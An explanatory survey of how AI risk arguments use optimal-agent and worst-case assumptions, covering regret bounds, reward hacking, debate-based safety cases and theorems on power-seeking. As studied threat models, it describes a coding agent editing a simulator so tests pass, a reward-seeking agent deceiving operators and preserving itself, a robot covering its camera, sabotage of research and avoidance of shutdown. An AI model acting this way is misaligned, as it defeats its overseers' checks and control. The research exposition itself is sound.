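# Worst-case and optimal-agent assumptions in AI risk threat modelling

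## The form of the argument

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI often have to reason about systems that nobody has built. They cannot test such a system, but they can suppose that its developers will train it on some score, and work out how a system that does well on that score would act. Under an optimal-agent assumption, the system acts in whatever way scores best. Under a worst-case assumption, it acts in the most harmful way consistent with a stated set of facts. Both assumptions appear in arguments that a system is safe and in threat models, which are explicit accounts of what could cause harm, by what route and with what abilities.

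Somebody who knows what score a system is assumed to maximise and what situation it is in can draw conclusions about its behaviour without knowing the size of the network, the order of its training data or anything about its inner workings. Critics reply that this is too little information, because the missing details determine how a trained system behaves.

### Scores, policies and regret

A machine-learning system is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers in small steps so that the outputs score better. The score is called a loss if lower is better and a reward if higher is better. A common loss is (y − ŷ)², where y is the right output and ŷ is the system's output. People also use "loss" for the average of such scores over many outputs, and they usually mean the average when they say a system reaches a low loss.

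For systems that act over time, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the standard framework, the Markov decision process. An environment in this framework has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a rule T(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) puts a number on each such step. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ:

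J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

A policy π* is optimal if no other policy beats it, so that J(π*) ≥ J(π) for every π. Several policies can tie for this, and a policy that is optimal for one reward in one environment may be hopeless for another. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one:

regret(π) = J(π*) − J(π)

Most systems face many situations, and there are two obvious ways to summarize their regret as a single number. The average case is the mean of regret(π, θ) over situations θ, weighted by how often each occurs. The worst case is the maximum of regret(π, θ) over all situations in a stated set, however rare.

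Average regret and worst-case regret can differ greatly. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose, for illustration, that the cheese is elsewhere in 2 of 100 training mazes, and that the mouse scores one point for reaching it and nothing otherwise. A mouse that always runs to the corner has an average regret of 0.02, which looks nearly perfect, but a worst-case regret of 1. If it were then placed in mazes where the cheese is mostly elsewhere, a change known as distribution shift, it would usually fail.

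### Four steps from a score to a conclusion

Arguments that start from a loss and end with a claim about behaviour mostly share one form. As premises, it looks like this:

1. The developers train the system on a loss L.
2. Some number ε marks a good score on L. In the extreme case, ε is the lowest loss that any policy can reach.
3. The trained system attains that score, so L(π) ≤ ε.
4. Every policy with L(π) ≤ ε behaves in way B.

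It follows that the system behaves in way B. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The first two premises are largely matters of choice. Premise 3, that the system attains the score, is a claim about what training produces, and only evidence about training can support it. Premise 4, that all policies that attain the score behave alike, is a claim about the loss and the environment, and one can sometimes prove it mathematically without knowing anything about training.

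The choice of ε involves a trade-off. Very few policies qualify at the optimum, which makes it easier to show that they all behave the same way but harder to believe that a real training run reaches the optimum. It is easier to believe that training meets a looser bound, but that bound allows a more varied set of policies.

The mouse example shows how much the result depends on the choice of score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat imperfect training as a process that may return any policy within ε of the best. They prove that if the developers score the average case, and the mazes that distinguish "go to the corner" from "go to the cheese" make up at most a share ε of training, then at least one policy within the threshold pursues the corner everywhere. If the developers instead minimise the worst-case regret, every policy within ε of the best stays within ε of optimal on any mix of mazes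 from the stated set. This second result requires that the developers can train on the distinguishing mazes and give a reliable reward there. In the experiments, training methods that aim at low worst-case regret did better than the standard method but did not always find the policy that the theorem describes, so the theorem's attainment premise sometimes failed.

### Arguing for danger and arguing for safety

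The same four steps can lead to opposite conclusions. Someone arguing that a system is dangerous shows that the best-scoring policy would do harm and assumes that a capable system will find it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe this as the case where the designers wrote down the wrong objective, so that maximising it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

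Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a recent and much more formal version in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their designer has preferences too complex to write down, so the agent works from a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. They define the agent's policy as the one that maximises the proxy reward in the true environment, which the agent knows. Under their conditions, such an agent does worse than a policy chosen in complete ignorance, unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about the designer's preferences. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The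 attainment premise is part of the definition of the agent. Marklund and colleagues say they have a very capable agent in mind, and their theorem does not establish whether any given training run would produce one.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), make a stronger assumption about the agent's motives. They hold that an agent trained by reinforcement keeps trying to maximise the rewards it anticipates, even after the rewards have stopped. If such an agent can reach the memory that stores its reward, overwriting it would bring it more reward than any honest work. The agent therefore has reason to deceive its operators and preserve itself until it can overwrite the memory safely. This argument assumes that the agent is a reward-seeker, meaning that it chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward, and not merely that its policy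 happens to score well.

A safety argument uses the steps to show that a system scoring this well cannot do harm. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, all at the UK AI Security Institute, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. Training takes the form of a debate. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a human judges them, and the training rewards them according to the verdict. A developer would then have to defend four claims:

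- Training has come close to an equilibrium of the debate game, where both debaters play their best strategies.
- Near such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Further training during deployment keeps the error rate under a limit ε.
- At an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues call this type of argument an "asymptotic guarantee", meaning that high performance in training implies approximate alignment. They say the attainment premise could fail because a model might avoid trying strategies that would earn a high reward, and training would then never reinforce those strategies. Nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee against this, they say, and they think nobody can currently make a strong case from the sketch.

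Their last claim also depends on the setting. An error rate is an average, which is reassuring only where a few errors can't do much damage. Paul Christiano formalizes this condition in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). If ρ is the most damage a single decision can do, k is the delay before retraining catches up with new data, and T is the number of decisions, the aim is to keep the total shortfall, compared with an aligned system, on the order of ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the shortfall per decision shrinks as T grows. But if a single decision can be ruinous, ρ is enormous and the bound is useless. Christiano also notes that the standard proof covers only convex losses, which excludes neural networks, though he gives informal reasons to expect a similar result for them.

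The burden of proof differs between the two uses. A safety argument fails if even one harmful policy fits within the bound, since the system might have that policy. A danger argument also requires showing that the system would end up with such a policy, and the optimal-agent assumption is the usual way to show this.

### Hubinger's definition of outer alignment

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, put the assumption into a definition that others have since adopted and debated. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), he calls an objective outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, are intent aligned. A model is intent aligned, roughly, if perfectly pursuing the goal its behaviour reveals would lead to no action that people would judge bad or dangerous.

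A footnote specifies that, in both training and deployment, the idealised model has optimal loss on every data point it encounters and, in reinforcement learning, follows the optimal policy in the environment it actually experiences. The corner-running mouse does not count against the objective "reach the cheese", because a mouse that misses the cheese anywhere is not optimal. The word "all" makes the test strict, since an objective fails if even one policy that ties for the best score is harmful. Hubinger's example of a failure is a model trained to maximise paperclips, where no amount of data would help.

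This is a coherent test of objectives, and it does not commit Hubinger to the view that real systems attain the optimum. He lists separate conditions for how the trained model behaves, including that it continues to pursue a suitable goal competently in situations unlike its training. Treating the verdict on the objective as a forecast about the system is a mistake, and Skalse and colleagues avoid it. Because reinforcement learning often produces mediocre policies, they do not assume that an agent finds the optimal one, but they also do not rule out a sudden jump in the proxy reward. They ask whether any change of policy could raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

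### A robot and a camera

Amodei and colleagues illustrate the problems they describe with a fictional robot that cleans an office. They point out that a robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might disable its own vision or cover the messes with something it cannot see through. A small variant with made-up numbers shows what each assumption contributes.

A camera on the wall photographs the room at the end of each shift, and software assigns the photo a loss between 0 and 1 based on how much mess is visible. The robot has three policies available.

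| Policy | Loss | Within a bound of 0.1? | Actual state of the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 0.05 | Yes | Clean apart from a few marks |
| Cover the camera | 0 | Yes | Dirty |
| Do nothing | 0.8 | No | Dirty |

Suppose the developers know that the trained robot's loss is at most 0.1. They can rule out that it does nothing, but they cannot tell whether it cleans or covers the camera, because both meet the bound.

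If we also assume that the robot attains the optimum, it covers the camera, which gives the lowest loss, 0. Honest cleaning has a regret of 0.05 as measured by the camera. Assuming the worst policy within the bound gives the same answer, because covering the camera leaves the dirtier room of the two policies that remain. The two assumptions agree only because of the policies in this example. Suppose there were a fourth policy, with a loss of 0.07, in which the robot cleans with a solvent whose fumes make the staff ill. Covering the camera would still be the optimum, but using the solvent would now be the worst policy within the bound.

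Tightening the bound does not help these developers, because at 0.03 the only policy left is covering the camera. They can instead change the software to give a blacked-out picture a loss of 1. Of the three original policies, only cleaning then falls within 0.1, so the developers have a sound safety argument for a robot with only those three options.

With the original loss, whether the robot cleans or covers the camera depends on facts the table leaves out. Perhaps the robot could never reach the camera during training, or it learned to clean first and the 0.05 improvement from covering was too small to make a switch likely. Perhaps the robot once bumped a cloth over the lens and training reinforced the result.

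### The two inferences in dispute

One dispute is over whether a trained system's behaviour can be inferred from its loss function. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), a short notice about an essay by its researcher Alex Turner, a prevalent strategy is to capture what people want in a loss function, train an AI on it, and get the AI to care only about optimising that loss. Turner argues that every step involves either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. If he is right, the lowest-loss policy is a much weaker guide to how a trained system will behave than the optimal-agent assumption implies.

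The other dispute is about the inference from "not ruled out" to "possible" or "likely". Covering the camera is consistent with a loss below 0.1, but it takes further argument to show that training could produce a robot that covers cameras, and more still to show that it probably will. Abdel Sadek and colleagues present their average-case result only as showing that failure is possible. They say that they have not modelled inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to favour some solutions over others that score equally well. Without a model of that tendency, nobody can infer from the theorem how often training would produce a mouse that runs to the corner.

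## What a bound on the loss guarantees

Suppose training has succeeded and the developers know that the loss is below some small number ε. The guarantee this gives them depends on whether ε limits the average loss, the regret, or the loss on each input separately. The average loss is the easiest to measure, but a bound on it is the least useful for ruling out rare disasters.

### Averages, regret and single inputs

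If the loss is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for any other, an average loss of one in a million means one harmful action per million decisions, or 100 in 100 million. Developers can accept that rate if each harmful action is a badly worded email. If a single harmful action can be fatal, the bound is useless as a guarantee, even though it is accurate.

To reduce the expected number of harmful actions to 0.01 over the same run, the developers would need an average rate of one in ten billion, which is very hard to confirm by testing. After n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a rate of one in ten billion at that confidence would take about 30 billion trials without a failure.

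An average loss also holds only for a particular mix of inputs, as with the mouse that always ran to the corner. An adversary can create the worst possible mix by sending only inputs on which the system fails. *Learning Theory*, a page of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists both shifted inputs and worst-case prompts among the reasons a model with a low training loss might act unsafely outside training.

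If the loss is below 1 on every input in a stated set, the system takes no harmful action on that set, however many decisions it makes and however often each input comes up. But the sets that matter are usually far too large to test exhaustively, so the bound needs a proof, and the proof doesn't cover inputs outside the set.

Regret measures how much less reward a whole course of action collects than the best policy would. If the first of a robot's thousand moves wrecks the only machine it needs, the robot has made only one mistake but loses nearly all the reward it could have collected. Low regret rules this out, but it does not rule out harm that the best-scoring policy would also do. In the office example, the robot that covered the camera had zero regret.

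### A learned reward with a small error

For many tasks, nobody can write down the reward. Developers instead train a reward model to predict it, usually from human judgements of examples, and then train a policy to score well on the predictions. A low reward-model loss is only indirect evidence about the policy.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that if a reward model's expected error on test data is low enough, the worst-case regret of the resulting policy is also low. But they also prove that for any fixed expected error, however small, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can have an error that low and still produce a policy with large regret. They call this an error-regret mismatch.

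The results are compatible because what counts as "low enough" depends on the data. A one-step example shows why. Let D(a) be the share of the test data that concerns action a, r(a) its true reward and r̂(a) the prediction. The expected error is

Σ D(a) · |r̂(a) − r(a)|

Suppose the model's average absolute error over the data is at most ε and every action makes up at least a share m of the data. Then its predicted reward for any action is off by at most ε/m. A policy that always picks the action with the highest predicted reward has a regret of at most 2ε/m, because the prediction could be up to ε/m too high for the chosen action and up to ε/m too low for the best one. With 100 equally common actions and an average error of 0.0001, the regret is at most 0.02.

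A reward model can have the same average error of 0.0001 on different data, in which an action with a true reward of 0 makes up only 0.0001 of the examples. The model can predict a reward of 1 for this action and be exactly right about everything else. If the best of the other actions is worth 0.9, the policy picks the worthless one every time and has a regret of 0.9. Testers who looked only at the average error would have seen no difference between this reward model and the previous one.

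In this example, the distribution shift came from training, which moved the policy towards whatever the reward model overrated. The environment did not change. Fluri and colleagues identify shifts of this kind as the main source of the mismatch. A common precaution, used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (a standard way of training chatbots), is to penalise the policy for moving far from a reference policy. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist with such penalties.

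A bound on regret therefore needs a condition on how well the data cover the places where a good policy would go. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this explicit in a related setting, in which an algorithm estimates how valuable actions are in a new environment. The regret is at most the estimation error times

C = B√(|A|κ) / ((1 − γ)τ√p)

Here B caps the size of the values, |A| is the number of actions, τ is a temperature that controls how random the policy is, and p is a lower limit on the probability that the best policy gives to any action. The bound depends on coverage through κ, which caps how many times more often a situation and action occur together under the best policy than in the data. If κ is 10,000 instead of 1, the bound on regret is 100 times larger for the same estimation error. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.999, so that the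 agent plans about ten times further ahead, multiplies the bound by another ten. If the best policy leads to a situation and action that never occur together in the data, κ is infinite and there is no bound.

Good coverage is not enough if the reward model's loss measures the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains a three-state example in which the reward that minimises the learning loss equals each state's long-run value plus a constant. One state has a true reward of −1 per step and is valuable only because it leads to a large reward. A policy that maximises the learned reward stays in that state and never gets the large reward. With the example's parameters set to ε = 0.1 and M = 10, the best policy averages a true reward of 0.75 per step, while the policy trained on the learned reward averages −1.

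### Retraining when mistakes are small

In Paul Christiano's low-stakes setting, developers deal with distribution shift by retraining the system on whatever inputs come up. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but it adapts, and the damage in the meantime is small by assumption. This is why Christiano thinks the setting isolates the problem of finding a good objective.

The argument in *Low stakes alignment* compares the system's decisions with an aligned system's, one at a time. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and is aligned at every later step. Let yₜ be the actual output and yₜ* the aligned one. Being aligned from step t + 1 onwards is worth the same whether one evaluates it just after decision t or just before decision t + 1, so the intermediate terms cancel and

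total shortfall = Σ [Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ)]

Each term is the loss from a single decision and is at most ρ. Standard results on online learning, where a system learns from a stream of examples as it acts, can then give the ρk√T bound stated earlier.

Suppose a decision can cost at most $1, the retraining delay k is 100, and the unstated constant is 1. Over a million decisions, the shortfall is at most $100,000, or 10 cents per decision. Over 100 million, it is at most $1 million, or one cent per decision. If one of those decisions could cost $10 billion, the bound would be ten billion times larger.

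An irreversible mistake can also make the assumption about k false. A system that disables its own retraining, or takes control of the computers that run it, will never be corrected by it. Christiano therefore assumes that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people. The regret bound assumes that no sudden takeover is possible, so it cannot be evidence against one.

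Low stakes do not make a system harmless either. Christiano describes a world where every large change takes thousands of small steps and people understand none of them. Things could get steadily worse there without any one decision mattering much. The argument above avoids this problem only because it starts from a perfect objective, which Christiano says nobody can compute. His fallback goal is to do as well in expectation as the aligned system, according to whoever is judging.

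### Guarantees in a world with traps

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme aims for guarantees that hold even when mistakes can be irreversible. It seeks to define an objective such that any system with a near-optimal score would be safe, and then to prove that some learning algorithm has low regret on it. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy argues that such a proof reduces the problem to becoming confident in its assumptions. She wants the guarantee to hold in each environment the agent might face, because an agent that does best on average over many possible worlds could still do badly in the real one.

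The simplest obstacle is a trap, which is Kosoy's (2019) term in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* for a state that, once entered, makes the agent lose reward in proportion to the time that follows. Suppose that in one environment action a earns 1 per step and action b leads to a state that earns 0 forever, while in a second environment the actions are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in cannot safely find out, so every algorithm fails badly in at least one of them.

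Most known regret bounds avoid the difficulty by assuming that there are no traps, letting the agent start again after each episode, or ignoring earlier mistakes when scoring later ones. Algorithms that explore at random are acceptable in a simulator but not in surgery because, as Kosoy points out, they will eventually enter every trap they come across.

Her solution is to let the agent ask for help. The agent keeps a list of N hypotheses about how the environment works and how a human advisor behaves. At intervals it draws one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis still on the list gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If any hypothesis gives no chance, the agent lets the advisor decide and learns from the result.

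The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every situation it must have at least some minimum probability of taking the action that is best in the long run. Under these conditions, Kosoy bounds the regret, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, by a constant times N^(3/2)(1 − γ)^(1/4), omitting a logarithmic factor and factors that depend on the advisor, the number of actions and the loss from recoverable errors. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on its regret falls by a factor of ten, while the number of requests for help grows only about tenfold.

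The bound is very loose in practice. With 1,000 hypotheses, N^(3/2) is about 31,600. If the constant and the omitted factors are set to 1, the bound guarantees a regret below 0.01 only when the planning horizon is at least about 10²⁶ steps. A machine that makes a billion decisions a second would need about three billion years to take that many steps. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the theorem does not show that it does. The theorem's main contribution is to show that an agent can learn to avoid traps if somebody already knows how to avoid them.

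Real advisors make fatal mistakes. Steven Byrnes's *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* explains a later proposal of Kosoy's that allows for this. It requires only that the AI leave the user no worse off, by the user's own expectations, than if it did not intervene. Suppose the user has at most a 1% chance of falling into a trap in the next hour. The AI imagines five courses of action the user might take and picks the one it thinks best. Even if it misjudges the danger completely, the chance of a trap is at most 5%. The AI takes over from the user only when it can show that the expected benefit outweighs this extra risk.

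The theorem also assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, a condition known as realisability. This cannot hold for an agent in the real world, partly because the world contains the computer that runs the agent, so a complete hypothesis would have to describe the agent itself. Kosoy's answer is infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions and can leave parts of the world undescribed. If the world were an endless sequence of bits, one hypothesis might be that every odd-numbered bit is zero, with no prediction about the rest. Kosoy has since analysed regret under such hypotheses for a version of linear bandits, but these are simple decision problems in which actions have no lasting consequences, so the analysis does not cover worlds with traps.

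Byrnes doubts that regret bounds can show indirectly that an AI is safe. Under Kosoy's approach, one can argue that an AI will not seize its off-switch because doing so would score badly enough to contradict the bound. Byrnes replies that if a class of algorithms tends to produce systems that pursue the wrong goal, nobody will prove the bound for that class without first solving that problem. Kosoy compares the approach to cryptography, where a proof covers every attack without listing them, so long as its mathematical assumptions hold.

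Kosoy's and Byrnes's positions are closer than they look. A proven bound would rule out every failure that lowers the score, whatever its cause. But Kosoy herself says that little can be proved about reinforcement learning with deep neural networks, because people understand deep learning so poorly, and Byrnes is concerned about where such a proof would come from. The guarantees are also limited to what the AI does through its official output. Keeping a program from exploiting the machine it runs on is a separate problem. Kosoy suggests running the program in encrypted form, but this is extremely slow.

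### From a debate score to a safe deployment

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses training scores, average error rates and retraining in one argument. Their AI agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The operators then reset the data centre. The top-level claims break down into premises that need very different kinds of support:

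| Premise | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play the game well | Theorem | Proved, on conditions |
| Training has settled down | Returns from further training shrink; outputs look reasonable | Measurable |
| It has settled near the best strategies overall | Results for simpler games; a guarantee against unexplored strategies | Assumed |
| Near that point, answers match those of an exhaustive debate | Theorem | Proved, on conditions |
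| An exhaustive debate reaches the truth | Theoretical arguments; trial debates; tests of simulated judges | Partly measurable |
| Small deviations from it would not change the answers | None offered | Assumed |
| The error rate stays low in deployment | Continued retraining | Assumed, with a measurable set-up |
| Sabotage takes at least Z bad actions | Expert threat modelling | Assumed |
| The agent takes fewer than Z in one run | Calculation from the error rate | Follows if the other premises hold |

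The entries marked measurable describe evidence that a future developer would collect. Buhl and colleagues could draw on some earlier experiments, in which debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked. Debate had not shown this benefit when the debaters had little or no extra information.

The sketch relied for its theorems on a protocol that had not yet been published. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) supplies it. The protocol is meant to deal with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. Suppose a large number is the product of two secret primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that a factor exists, but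 neither can tell which range it is in, so her opponent cannot point to the false claim.

In the new protocol, a prover called Alice splits her claim into smaller ones, and an estimator called Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice earns a reward for identifying which of Bob's probabilities are wrong and in which direction. The process repeats on one of the smaller claims until they reach one that a human can judge. In the example, Bob gives every range a small chance of containing the factor. Alice has no better information than Bob, so she cannot earn a reward from the flaw she has hidden.

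The resulting theorem shows how much a training guarantee can require. Suppose each debater's payoff is within α of what their best strategy would get, with Alice committing to her strategy first. If α is below ε/ρ^(d+1), Alice's answers are correct with probability above 1 − 5ε. Here d is the depth of the debate and ρ (unrelated to Christiano's ρ) measures how sensitive a conclusion is to errors in the claims beneath it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a ρ of 4 for the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. With that value and a depth of 5, guaranteeing 95% accuracy requires α to be below about 2.4 millionths, on a scale where payoffs run from −1 to 1. The theorem also requires that, on all but a similarly tiny share of questions, Alice can answer all the smaller questions and her argument is stable enough.

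The definition of stability in an earlier preprint caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects. In both the theorem and the sketch, instability mainly threatens usefulness, because an honest Bob can still defeat false arguments but Alice may lose even when her arguments are true.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training worked. However, their theorem shows that for every dishonest Alice, some Bob can hold her payoff down, and training might not find that Bob. Buhl and colleagues propose a partial check: freeze Alice, train Bob further and see whether her reward falls. The check would miss a case where Bob also avoids the arguments that would expose her.

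Even if training succeeds, the developers know only the average error rate. Buhl and colleagues do not know which errors will remain, so they assume that each is as harmful as a maximally competent adversary could make it. They then argue that a few such errors cannot add up to sabotage. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a run contains 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.001, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. The average run then contains ten bad actions, but one run in five could contain 50 if the others contained none. The calculation therefore needs information about how errors cluster. The sketch relies on resets to stop the agent from coordinating across runs, though Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

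They also give a version of Christiano's bound for an imperfect objective, in which the total shortfall is on the order of ρk√T + ρε′T, where ε′ is the error rate that remains after training. The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, T, so retraining never removes it. With ρ equal to 1, an error rate of one in a million and 100 million decisions, the second term is 100 harmful actions, the same number as before.

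*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that researchers mostly use alignment safety cases to justify a finished system at deployment, and focus too little on reducing eventual harms. In aviation or nuclear power, by contrast, engineers build the case alongside the system and use it to find and reduce hazards throughout the system's life. The paper's criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to many other safety cases, since the sketch prescribes both the training method and the conditions of deployment. But the sketch covers harm in little depth and works through only one of its three threat models, the sabotage of research papers.

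Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails where a single error could be catastrophic. Retraining comes too late, and the system might behave well in training and then act differently once it has the chance. One of their proposals is to apply debate to candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, and to generate many so that at least one is likely to be good. They think this might keep the error rate from drifting, but it would not be enough to show that the remaining errors are harmless.

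## Optimal policies and the pursuit of power

A bound on regret does not rule out harm that the best-scoring policy would also cause. Some researchers expect that kind of harm from capable agents with almost any goal. A robot that is off cannot fetch coffee or search for a cancer cure, and a robot with more money and computing power can usually achieve more of its goal, whatever that is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals help with a wide range of final goals, so he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Others have since named power as one of these intermediate goals.

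Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into a theorem. They fix an environment, leave the reward unspecified, and ask which actions are optimal for most of the rewards an agent could have. They still assume that the agent acts optimally for whatever reward it has.

### An off switch and three rooms

Suppose a robot has two actions. One switches it off permanently. The other takes it into a hallway, from which it can enter a garden, a kitchen or a workshop, and it then stays in whichever it enters. The robot therefore has four possible end states.

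This is a Markov decision process without a reward. Turner and colleagues attach rewards only to states, so R(s) is the reward for each step the robot spends in state s. If the robot is very patient, meaning its discount factor γ is close to 1, the reward it collects in the hallway hardly matters, and its best policy is to go to whichever end state has the highest reward.

If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, for example uniformly between 0 and 1, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Only one of the four is shutdown, so avoiding shutdown is optimal three times in four. With 999 rooms, it would be optimal 999 times in 1,000.

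How often staying on is optimal depends on the robot's patience. If γ is 0, only the reward of the next state matters, and that state is either "off" or the hallway. If the hallway's reward comes from the same distribution, staying on is optimal in only half of cases, however many rooms there are.

### Power as average attainable value

Turner and colleagues define an agent's options by the states it can visit. For a policy π that starts in state s, they add up the expected visits to every state, with later visits discounted:

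f = E[e₀ + γe₁ + γ²e₂ + …]

Here eₜ is a list of zeros with a single 1 for the state the agent is in at step t. The value of the policy is the sum of each entry of f times that state's reward. The agent's options in s are all the lists f that some policy can produce from s. The robot has one option once it is off and three in the hallway.

An agent's power in a state is, roughly, the value it could get from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

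POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the value of the best policy for a given reward function R, and the formula averages over a distribution of reward functions. It subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over its current state. The factor in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1.

If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the robot's power is 1/2 when it is off, because it can only get that state's reward. In the hallway its power is 3/4, because it can pick the best of three rooms and the best of three uniform draws averages 3/4. An action is power-seeking compared with another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much power as the other action does.

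Power in this sense is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and its definition does not involve other people. An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and the alternative to a power of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because going to the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions.

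### What "most reward functions" means

The figure of three in four depends on a particular distribution over reward functions. For example, if the designers always give "off" the highest reward, a patient robot always switches itself off. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on the choice of distribution, so they counted permutations. A permutation of a reward function keeps the same numbers but changes which states get them. All the permuted versions of one reward function make up its orbit. One action counts as optimal over another for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many versions favour the first as favour the second.

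Take the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four end states. "Off" gets the 4 in six of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18, so the ratio is again three to one. Swapping pairs of rewards shows why:

| Version | Off | Garden | Kitchen | Workshop | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| Swap off and garden | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Stay on |
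| Swap off and kitchen | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Stay on |
| Swap off and workshop | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Stay on |

Each of the six versions that favour switching off yields three that favour staying on, and the resulting 18 are all different. The argument works for any four different numbers, and also for a distribution over reward functions, which one can permute in the same way.

The general theorem replaces the rooms with sets of options. One set contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first. If the options in state s contain a copy of those in s′, then s has at least as much power as s′ for most distributions of reward, at any discount factor. Under further conditions on how the agent can reach the states, the action that leads to more options is also optimal for most rewards.

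Few environments have symmetries this exact. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a second version for agents that maximise their average reward per step. It compares only the patterns of states that an agent can keep up forever, so it doesn't matter how the agent gets there. In the video game Pac-Man, a player next to a ghost can either move towards it and die, or move away and reach thousands of other lasting states. Moving away is optimal for most reward functions, though most of them don't resemble the game's usual score.

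In the first paper, "most" means only that at least as many permutations favour staying on as favour switching off, with a strict majority in some orbits. The paper covers finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents would seek power.

### Agents that are not optimal

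In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption of optimality. They consider any procedure that takes settings θ and returns a probability for each outcome. For example, the procedure might be an entire training run, with a reward function as its settings.

Let A be one set of outcomes (here "off") and B another (here the three rooms). The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is some permutation of the settings such that, whenever the procedure makes A more likely than B under θ, it makes B more likely than A under the permuted θ.

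To get a ratio, Turner and Tadepalli require n such permutations for each θ that favours A. The permuted settings must all be distinct and belong to the range under consideration. Every orbit then contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. For the off switch, n is 3.

The more general result also covers a robot that often fails to choose the best end state. Suppose that each extra point of reward doubles the robot's chance of choosing an end state, so that rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give weights of 16, 8, 4 and 2. If "off" has the reward of 4, the robot switches itself off with a probability of 16/30, or 53%. In every other arrangement of the rewards, the probability is at most 8/30, or 27%. The robot is therefore still more likely to stay on than to switch off in 18 of the 24 arrangements.

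Even a robot that ignores its reward and picks an end state at random meets the basic condition, because it stays on three times in four under any settings. It tends to avoid shutdown without pursuing anything. A robot that switches itself off under all settings does not meet the condition.

The remaining assumption, about how behaviour responds to changes in the settings, can fail in practice. If a company successfully trains all its robots to switch off on request, whatever other task it rewards, then rearranging the rewards for the rooms does not change whether they switch off when asked. Or the company might only ever use rewards that give "off" the top score when an operator asks for it. The permuted rewards then lie outside the range under consideration, and the count no longer applies.

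Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful training methods will be more retargetable, because developers can direct a general-purpose method towards many different tasks. Their worked example is the first move in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent that maximises its immediate reward can go down or choose one of four other actions.

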